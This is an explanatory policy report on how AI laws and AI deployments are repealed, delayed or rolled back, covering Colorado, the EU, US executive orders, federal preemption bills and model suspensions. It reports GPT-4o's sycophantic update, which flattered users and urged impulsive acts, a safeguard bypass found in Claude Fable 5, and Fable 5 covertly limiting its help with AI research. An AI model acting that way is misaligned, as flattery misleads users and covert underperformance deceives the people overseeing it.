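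The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill described in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019), would reverse the default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it. The Brennan Center has recommended the same limit, and Representative Chip Roy put forward a new version of the bill in June 2026. The bill would give Congress much more control over disputed emergencies, but if dozens of routine ones also needed votes, members might approve them in bulk, much as British MPs did with the Coronavirus Act's powers.

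The same weakness could easily appear in an AI law. If a block on an unsafe model under the Senate's September draft expired after one year, but the official who imposed it could renew it alone, the developer would gain little from the end date. To let the block expire, that official would have to admit a mistake, or at least accept the blame if the model later caused harm.

### The UK's plan to let thousands of laws expire at once

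When the UK left the EU, it kept thousands of EU-derived laws on subjects including food labels, aircraft safety and holiday pay. In September 2022 the government introduced a bill under which almost all of them would expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers kept or replaced them.

Departments first had to find the laws. The government's public catalogue grew from about 2,400 laws in mid-2022 to more than 4,800 by May 2023. A law that officials overlooked might have expired without anyone choosing to repeal it. Businesses would then have had to work out which of their duties still existed.

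In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, dropped the automatic expiry. In a statement quoted by Local Government Lawyer, she said the programme was becoming more about preserving EU laws to reduce legal risk than about "prioritising meaningful reform". Staff were spending their time saving laws one by one, which left less time to decide which ones to improve.

The final act reversed the default by naming 587 laws that would expire at the end of 2023 and keeping everything else in force. The law firm Macfarlanes observed in *Retained EU Law Act receives Royal Assent* that much of the list was already redundant. The government still planned to repeal or reform more than half of the inherited laws, according to a January 2024 statement on Parallel Parliament (2024), but it would do this law by law and report on progress every six months until June 2026.

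The number of laws can't be the whole explanation, because Australia's ten-year system also covers thousands of instruments. Australia staggers the expiry dates and gives long notice. The UK bill gave every department the same deadline, 15 months after the bill's introduction, and nobody had fully counted the laws it covered. A government that wanted to apply sunset clauses to its existing AI rules would do better to list those rules first and stagger their expiry dates.

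### Revoking the US executive order on AI

A president can cancel an executive order with a signature. Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, was the centre of his administration's AI policy. It gave dozens of agencies tasks and deadlines, and it directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. It was one of 78 actions he cancelled in a single document, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums*.

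The order's remaining instructions ended at once, so agencies no longer had a presidential command to finish tasks still under way. The reporting programme lost its main support before the Commerce Department had completed a rule, proposed in September 2024, that would have required developers to report regularly.

But most of the order's deadlines had already passed. Agencies had appointed chief AI officers, and NIST, the government's standards institute, had published guidance on the risks of generative AI. Revoking the order didn't withdraw any of this. Three days later, a second order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to change or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025).

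The White House budget office had also issued two memos, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The second order gave the office 60 days to revise them, according to Mondaq's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, and the replacements came out on April 3, 2025. These loosened some requirements but kept the chief AI officers, the public lists of AI uses, and minimum safeguards for the most consequential uses. A 2020 law required the budget office to issue guidance on AI, so it needed some policy with or without Biden's order.

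The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside NIST two days after Biden's order, also survived. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on competitiveness in its mission.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order took effect the day he signed it, but his administration took more than two months to decide what to keep from the memos and nearly five months to decide what to keep of the institute. The parts that lasted had staff, a basis in statute or a use that the new administration also valued. The reporting duty had few of these advantages. A later president could restore Biden's order just as quickly, because nothing like the Congressional Review Act's ban on reissuing overturned rules applies to it.

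### What speed depends on

These procedures differ most in whose agreement they require. The president could revoke the AI order alone. A Congressional Review Act repeal needs a majority in each chamber and a president willing to sign, which in practice means waiting for a change of party. Ending an emergency over a veto needs two-thirds of both chambers, and Congress has never managed it. The length of the debate matters much less. The emergencies act can force a vote in under three weeks, but that helps little when the president who declared the emergency can veto the result.

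If a legislature wants fast repeal to catch mistakes in AI rules, it should therefore give the power to repeal a rule to someone other than its author, such as a legislative majority or an independent regulator, within the constitutional limit that *Chadha* places on Congress. Giving more people this power also makes it more likely that a good rule will be repealed for a bad reason, so this approach suits rules whose loss would be easy to repair.

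How quickly a rule can be repealed also depends on what replaces it. If an older law already covers the same subject, as the UK's 1984 public health act did during the pandemic, a repeal can take effect overnight without much trouble. If officials need to write a replacement, the repeal has to wait until they finish drafting it, unless everyone accepts a period with no rule in place.

The main objection to fast repeal is that companies can't comply with rules that keep getting repealed. A developer might spend a year building an audit team for a rule that Congress then cancels. Competitors that delayed compliance then have an advantage, which encourages every company to delay next time. Revesz argues that the wider use of the Congressional Review Act also threatens long-settled decisions, including existing oil and gas leases on federal land.

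Defenders of the act answer that regulators should be accountable to elected politicians. In *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026), Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues that agencies should submit such decisions to Congress. Repeals are also rare. US agencies issue roughly 3,000 rules a year, so 43 repeals in three decades is about one rule in 2,000. That low rate is less reassuring for AI, because Congress picks the rules that the parties fight over, and AI rules may well be among them.

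Fast repeal causes less instability when everyone knows how long a rule is exposed to it. Under the original practice of the Congressional Review Act, a company could look up when the 60 days ended and invest with some confidence after that. That became harder when Congress found ways to restart the clock on old decisions. The GAO has recommended that Congress define when it has "received" a rule, which would remove some of the doubt, but a firm cut-off based on the publication date would remove more.

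A legislature can also decide quickly but let the change take effect slowly. A repealed AI rule could have a wind-down period like the one for Colorado's agencies. Ordinary legislation, which Colorado and the EU have both used to change their AI laws, can also delay when a change takes effect. The notice needed depends on what the repeal does. A developer can stop commissioning audits within days of learning that they are no longer compulsory, but a hospital about to lose permission to use an AI diagnostic tool may need months to find another. If the tool is dangerous enough, an immediate order to withdraw it may still be justified.

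## AI laws that were delayed, rewritten or given an end date

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, but it put no sunset clause in SB 24-205, the broad AI law that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The legislature postponed that law once and then replaced it. The EU has also postponed the central part of its AI Act. Both revisited their laws without an expiry date, which weakens one of the main arguments for sunset clauses, that lawmakers need a deadline to make them reconsider a law. But both acted before the duties took effect, under heavy pressure from the companies that would have had to comply.

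### Colorado's AI Act

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The duties were due to start on February 1, 2026.

When Polis signed the act, he warned that it would create a "complex compliance regime" and asked for changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. Legislators failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they again couldn't agree on the substance and moved the start date to June 30, 2026.

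In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, criticising Colorado's by name. In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Colorado law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the suit relied on the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that the federal Justice Department moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI to delay enforcement, and the judge made the agreement a court order.

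In May 2026 both houses passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by overwhelming majorities. Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect.

| In the 2024 act | In the 2026 replacement |
| --- | --- |
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Removed, though ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Removed |
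| Reports to the attorney general | Removed |
| Notice to people before a company uses AI in a major decision about them | Kept, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Kept, with a 30-day limit |
| Right to correct personal data and ask for human review | Kept, but companies owe a review only where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement by the attorney general alone | Kept, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |

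EPIC, a privacy group, considers the removed duties important safety requirements, while Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies, calls them burdensome. Both agree that the remaining law mainly requires disclosure. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both acts, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he may have been a little ahead of his time.

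The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also Weiser's deadline for adopting detailed rules under it. He published a draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules will come out only shortly before companies have to follow them. Weiser's office has offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants a firmer promise, preferably that no duty under the rules applies until 12 months after he publishes the final version. The duties would then start in late 2027 or later, more than three and a half years after Polis signed the first act. Technology and banking groups also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer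 Compliance Window*, while EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stricter rules.

The lawsuit continued after Colorado replaced the law it challenged. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that the case was still open and enforcement was still suspended. The court's order also covers the replacement law, and it bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. If the court hasn't ruled by January, a company could break the new law that month and never face a state penalty for it.

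In July, two months after the repeal, a Trump administration proposal still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### Whether a sunset clause would have helped Colorado

An end date would probably have made little difference to Colorado's 2024 AI act. The best argument for an end date is that legislators will have learned something by the deadline, but nobody could learn how this act worked because its duties never applied. Suppose the act had been set to expire in May 2027, three years after Governor Polis signed it. Even if the duties had started on the postponed date, legislators would have had less than 11 months of experience with them by the deadline, and they would have needed to write the renewal bill well before then.

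An end date might have softened the opposition in 2024 by making the law look like a trial. But much of the cost came at the beginning, since a company has to set up a risk-management programme and assess its systems however long the law lasts. Companies facing those costs would have lobbied for a delay anyway, and xAI's constitutional objections applied from the first day.

A sunset clause could have left Coloradans with fewer rights. Because the 2024 act was permanent, its opponents needed a new bill to repeal it, and supporters could ask for something in return. They kept the notices, the explanations and a qualified right to human review. If the act had been about to expire, its opponents could have waited instead of negotiating.

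The start date had most of the effects people expect from a sunset deadline. The legislature had to return to the subject twice, because the duties would otherwise have taken effect. This meant the companies had to get a bill passed, whereas under a sunset clause the law's supporters would have had to.

The replacement contains one end date. Companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, but this grace period ends on January 1, 2030. Enforcement will then become stricter unless companies that want to keep the grace period can get the legislature to extend it. This is a sensible use of expiry, because the reason for leniency is that the rules are unfamiliar, and companies will get used to them. On the day he signed the AI law, Polis also signed one that makes state agencies review their rules every five years, but it only requires a review and won't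 end any AI rules by itself.

### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, started in February 2025. The heaviest duties, which concern high-risk systems, were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies would show compliance largely by following technical standards, but Europe's standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for finishing them.

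In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that once it decided the standards and other guidance were adequate, the duties would begin six months later for uses such as hiring and 12 months later for products. If it never made that decision, they would begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and on August 2, 2028 for products.

The European Parliament and the member states dropped the trigger and kept the two backstop dates, which became law in 2026. They wanted companies to know when the duties would start. Under the proposal, a company planning its budget in early 2026 couldn't have known whether it had one year or nearly two. It would also have had to guess what the Commission would consider adequate, and affected companies would have had reason to lobby the Commission to wait.

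The fixed date gives more certainty but could delay the duties. If the standards had been ready at the end of 2026, the trigger would have started the hiring and credit duties in mid-2027, about five months before the fixed date of December 2027. The fixed date also doesn't guarantee that the standards will be ready. If they are still missing by then, the EU will have to apply the duties without them or pass another amendment.

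The postponement will also have effects after 2027. The act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The 16-month delay gives companies more time to put systems on the market under that exemption. Many AI products change so often that they will lose the exemption quickly, but an employer could keep using an exempt hiring tool for years if the vendor never redesigned it.

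The AI Act has no sunset clause, but it has a review clause. The Commission must consider every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, and must report on the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. By the 2029 deadline, the hiring and credit duties will have applied for 20 months instead of the three years originally planned, and the product duties for 12 months. The first full review will therefore have much less evidence to draw on.

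The Commission's power to amend certain parts of the act by itself, including the list of high-risk uses, lasts for five years from August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the member states object. This differs from a sunset clause because the power continues if no one acts. The Commission must at least report on how it has used the power before each renewal.

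### A federal draft with an end date, and a bill without one

The draft Great American AI Act includes sunset clauses from the start. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) confirms that the transparency and audit duties and the preemption of state laws would all end after three years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, confirms that the provisions on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would also end after three years.

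DLA Piper doesn't list the whistleblower protections among the sections that would expire. They would cover employees who report violations of federal AI law, so they would lose much of their value once the main federal duties ended.

The sponsors wanted the preemption to expire so that Congress would have "to remain engaged on this issue" as courts decided cases and the technology changed, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Cato Institute thinks the expiration date is the draft's greatest weakness. It likes much of the system, but warns that most of it would wind down after three years and that a change in the political mood could erase any progress companies and regulators had made.

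The timetable supports part of Cato's objection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the first audits would be due within a year of enactment and then every six months. If the first round came at the end of that year, Congress would have four rounds of reports by the middle of the third year, by which time it would need to be drafting the renewal. Four rounds might be enough to show what audits cost and whether auditors can get the documents they ask for, but catastrophes are too rare for four rounds to show much about whether audits prevent them.

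CAISI's own expiry is harder to defend. Trahan's office says the draft would raise the agency's authorised budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. But it would be recruiting people who can earn far more at an AI company, and its legal basis would end in three years. CAISI would also collect the audit reports, so Congress would most need its advice shortly before the expiry, when its staff would have the most reason to look for other jobs. Congress could let the duties expire without setting an end date for the agency that evaluates them.

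Cato's worry about lost progress is less convincing for developers. The draft borrowed most of its duties from laws in California, New York and Illinois, and those laws could apply again once the preemption ended. A developer would have little reason to drop its safety framework in year three if California was about to require one. The worry is more convincing for licensed auditors, because Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits, and it doesn't license the auditors.

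Earlier cases partly support Trahan's hope that a deadline would keep Congress engaged. Section 702's deadlines led to real changes in the law, but the cyber information-sharing law's deadlines have mostly led to short extensions in spending bills. Congress could easily end up extending a preemption the same way if it mattered to the richest AI companies.

*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner) describes opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups, and DLA Piper notes that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that even the president, Congress and the courts together will not displace state AI laws without a bipartisan deal.

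The sponsors then turned the part about advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and dropped the end date. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), they introduced it on July 23 and the House referred it to two committees. The section-by-section summary on Trahan's official website lists no sunset clause for either the preemption or the federal duties. In Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan praises the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". A three-year end date would have made that promise less credible.

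The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's. It would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks from advanced models, but would leave them free to regulate how people use AI. However, it would last until Congress passed another law to end it, whereas the draft's preemption would have expired after three years if Congress did nothing.

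Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that without a sunset clause, the preemption would restrict states permanently. It also points out that the preemption would start immediately, although a market of qualified auditors would take years to develop. The second problem could be worse, because state rules would stop before the federal ones were working. Congress could fix it by letting the preemption begin only when the federal audits do.

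The bill does put end dates on orders issued under one of its strongest powers. The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new written finding that the danger still existed. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits are much stricter than those in the National Emergencies Act, under which a president can renew an emergency simply by giving notice.

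Congress hasn't passed any of this. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That week, some House Democrats urged the speaker to postpone a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Democrats' midterm victory could still bring a federal standard, though not an end to the differences between states.

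### The failed moratorium of 2025

An earlier attempt to restrain the states had a much later end date. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. Forty state attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed the moratorium, though his own governor, Polis, supported it.

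In the Senate, supporters offered to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five. By Gersen's formula, with the same discount as before, opponents would lose 6.5v under a ten-year moratorium and 4.1v under a five-year one, where v is their first-year loss. The compromise would therefore have reduced their loss by a little over a third. It collapsed within days, after Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated it, decided that its exceptions for laws protecting children and artists were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the moratorium out of the bill.

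So the shorter period didn't save the moratorium, because opponents cared more about which laws it would block and what would replace them. The draft Great American AI Act changed the length, the scope and the replacement. Its preemption would have lasted three years, so by the same formula opponents would have lost 2.7v even if it had been as broad as the moratorium. It would have blocked only laws on how companies develop models, and replaced them with federal duties. It still met strong opposition, but it had sponsors from both parties.

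Supporters of preemption often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a model. The Center for American Progress contrasts it with the moratorium because the tax act was narrow and had a sunset provision. The contrast in scope is fair, but the one in expiry is weaker, since the moratorium would also have ended and Congress eventually made the tax ban permanent. The more important difference may be that the moratorium would have lasted ten years, which is an extremely long time in AI, given that ChatGPT was two and a half years old when the House voted.

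### Whose laws should expire

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, favours federal preemption of many state AI laws, but he has also argued that states should put sunset clauses in any AI laws they pass. He reasons that legislators know little about where the technology is going, so a law written today may soon do more harm than good, and the state may never repeal it. Critics of preemption can make the same argument about Congress, as Americans for Responsible Innovation does when it complains that the FRONTIER Act has no end date.

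Uncertainty applies to both state AI laws and federal preemption, so it can't settle this alone, but the two have different effects when they expire. When a state AI law expires, the people it protected lose that protection until the legislature acts again. That can take time, because some legislatures meet for only a few months a year, and the Texas legislature normally meets every other year. If a federal preemption expired, companies would face the cost of complying with the rules that several states already have, but the public would still have some rules in place.

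Preemption also reduces what legislators can learn. If California requires safety frameworks, Illinois adds audits and a third state does neither, Congress can compare the results. A federal law that displaces all three would leave Congress at the deadline with evidence about its own system but nothing current to compare it with. This is a good reason to give preemption an end date, and an even better reason to keep it narrow.

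Supporters of preemption can reasonably reply that the states may not be running separate experiments. The Cato Institute notes that technology companies often follow one strict state's law everywhere. If every developer followed California's rules nationwide, comparing California with a state that had no rules would reveal very little. This argument is strongest for large developers, which sell the same model in every state. Laws on how employers or police use AI differ more in practice, because those users mostly operate in one place.

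### Utah, California and Canada

Utah has come closest to using a sunset clause as theorists recommend. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on May 1, 2024 and was due to expire a year later. It required businesses to disclose in certain situations that a customer was dealing with generative AI, and it created a state office to study AI and test lighter rules with individual companies. The deadline led the legislature, in early 2025, to extend the act to July 2027 and narrow the disclosure duty, mainly to cases where a customer asks or where a licensed professional uses AI for something sensitive, such as health advice. Legislators had only about ten months of experience with the act by then, so they may have been responding more to complaints from businesses than to evidence about customers.

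A 2019 California law banned police from using facial recognition with body cameras from January 1, 2020, and it expired three years later. A bill to make the ban permanent failed in the state senate in 2022. The ban's effects were hard to study because few if any California police forces were using the technology with body cameras when it began, and none could lawfully start. The three years therefore produced no local evidence about wrongful arrests or solved crimes. A temporary ban on a new use of AI will often have this problem. Legislators can learn from places that allow the use, but they can do that without putting an end date on their own ban.

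California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, includes a review clause. From 2027, the state's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The definition of a frontier model currently depends on whether its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that could become too high or too low. The legislature can ignore the advice, in which case the existing definitions stay in force.

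The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold and would let a federal official raise it, but not lower it, without a vote. If developers found ways to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to lower the threshold itself. This arrangement protects the companies covered by the act from uncertainty better than it protects the public.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never became law. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, and Parliament debated it and considered amendments for two and a half years. It died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament as he announced his resignation. Its failure had more to do with the government's collapse than with its merits. The FRONTIER Act could end in a similar way in January.

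### How long AI measures have lasted

Statutes usually outlast executive orders, but the short record of AI measures only partly follows this pattern.

| Measure | Type | Adopted | What happened | Time to that change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Statute | May 2024 | Replaced in May 2026 before its duties took effect | 2 years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Statute | Mid-2024 | Postponed in 2026 | About 2 years |
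| Utah AI Policy Act | Statute with a sunset clause | March 2024 | Extended and narrowed in March 2025 | 1 year |
| California body-camera ban | Statute with a sunset clause | October 2019 | Expired in January 2023 | Just over 3 years |
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Under 15 months |
| White House memo on agencies' use of AI | Executive directive | March 2024 | Replaced in April 2025 | 1 year |
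| Order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Executive directive | June 2026 | Lifted the same month | 18 days |

The two broad statutes without a sunset clause lasted about two years before a major change, not much longer than Biden's executive order. An order can last for many years if the next president doesn't object to it, as when Biden left Trump's 2019 order on AI in place for his whole term. How long an order lasts seems to depend more on when the presidency next changes party than on anything in its text. Biden signed his order less than 15 months before he left office, which would have been a short time for any policy that needed new regulations.

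Colorado and the EU changed their AI laws before the main duties applied, when companies had spent relatively little on compliance and few people had come to rely on the protections. These changes don't show that legislatures will fix permanent AI laws without being forced to. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to revise a broad AI law after five years in force.

Nearly every change in the table also gave AI developers and users more freedom, partly because the table leaves out the many new laws. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on advanced models since September 2025, and Mills reports that duties under a new Connecticut AI law began in October 2026. Legislatures have so far tightened AI regulation mostly by passing new statutes, and loosened it by delaying, narrowing or dropping existing ones.

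## Rollbacks and suspensions of AI systems in use

In June 2026 Anthropic took less than five hours to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after the US government restricted them, while Colorado took two years to replace its AI act. Switching a model off is the last step in reversing a deployment, and the earlier steps often take longer.

The delay between putting a faulty model or feature into use and fully withdrawing it has three parts. *Detection* lasts until someone who can withdraw it learns of the fault, *decision* lasts until that person orders a withdrawal, and *execution* lasts until users no longer get the faulty version. Harm can build up during all three, so a company that can roll back a model in an hour may still expose its users to a fault for weeks.

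### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and by the next day all users had it. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

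OpenAI watched users' reactions for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This is a quick way to limit the damage because it doesn't require changing the model itself. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which it still had ready to run. The rollback took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

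About five days passed between the start of OpenAI's update and the end of the rollback. Rolling back twice as fast would have cut this by about 12 hours, or a tenth. OpenAI had a chance to avoid all five days by catching the problem before launch, because some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI launched the update anyway because its other tests looked good. Automated tests of the model's behaviour found little wrong. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

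The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it also uses such ratings to judge A/B tests. An overly agreeable model is therefore likely to score well in both training and the A/B test.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule its human testers. That is easy to agree with in hindsight, but OpenAI didn't say how often its testers think a new model feels off. If they say so about most updates, always heeding them would block many good ones.

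OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measurements look good, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. These changes mostly aim to catch problems before launch. OpenAI did not set a time limit for rolling back any future bad update.

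### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in their own software.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). The officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*,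 2026).

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 pm Eastern time, according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic argued the finding was minor, and the deadline passed with the models still running. At 5:21 pm the company received a Commerce Department directive barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

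#### Stated and unstated reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the restrictions applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited export laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about the bypass. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

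Other disputes had already strained relations between Anthropic and the government. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic had also added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This history left doubt about what Anthropic had to fix to get its models back, though it doesn't prove that the bypass was a pretext.

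#### Anthropic's objection

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. The company wrote that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of advanced models. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute.

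Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

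A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

The evidence favours Anthropic on the size of the danger. If older models could do the same things, removing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. But officials had less than two days to judge a warning from a credible source, and few suspensions will ever be less disruptive than that of a three-day-old model. A pause of a few days to check the report seems defensible, but the case for keeping Fable 5 off for 18 days is much weaker.

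#### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on June 30. Fable 5 began to return on July 1, first on Anthropic's own platforms and then on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

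Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens both requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

Anthropic also made commitments that went well beyond the bypass. It promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious bypasses and misuse, and computing power for government tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, says Anthropic made similar commitments "in exchange" for the end of the controls. Some of them built on existing work and may well be useful. But Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse, because it was preparing to list its shares and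 its best models were offline.

Even when a government fully lifts a suspension, users may not get back everything they had. The restored service has a new classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance, including blocked answers to basic questions in biology.

#### The effect on customers

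Amazon's cloud service revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Products built on the model then failed too. The web-hosting company Netlify told customers on the morning of June 13 that requests to Fable 5 through its service were failing. Netlify marked the incident resolved two days later, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), but the model stayed off for another two weeks.

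Anthropic's other models kept running, so many customers could switch to Opus 4.8, though for some this took more than changing a model name. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, advised them to check their promises to clients, their testing procedures and their industry's rules before switching. It also warned that such an order could affect software set to adopt the latest model automatically, even if no one had chosen that model.

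The suspension also hurt safety, because Mythos 5's users were trying to fix weaknesses in their own systems and had to work without the model for two weeks. The disruption would probably have been much greater if customers had been building on the two models for a year.

### Smaller reversals

Anthropic had already reversed one Fable 5 policy before the government stepped in. At launch, the model covertly limited its help with AI research. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and the reversal came about a day after the release, Fortune (2026) reported.

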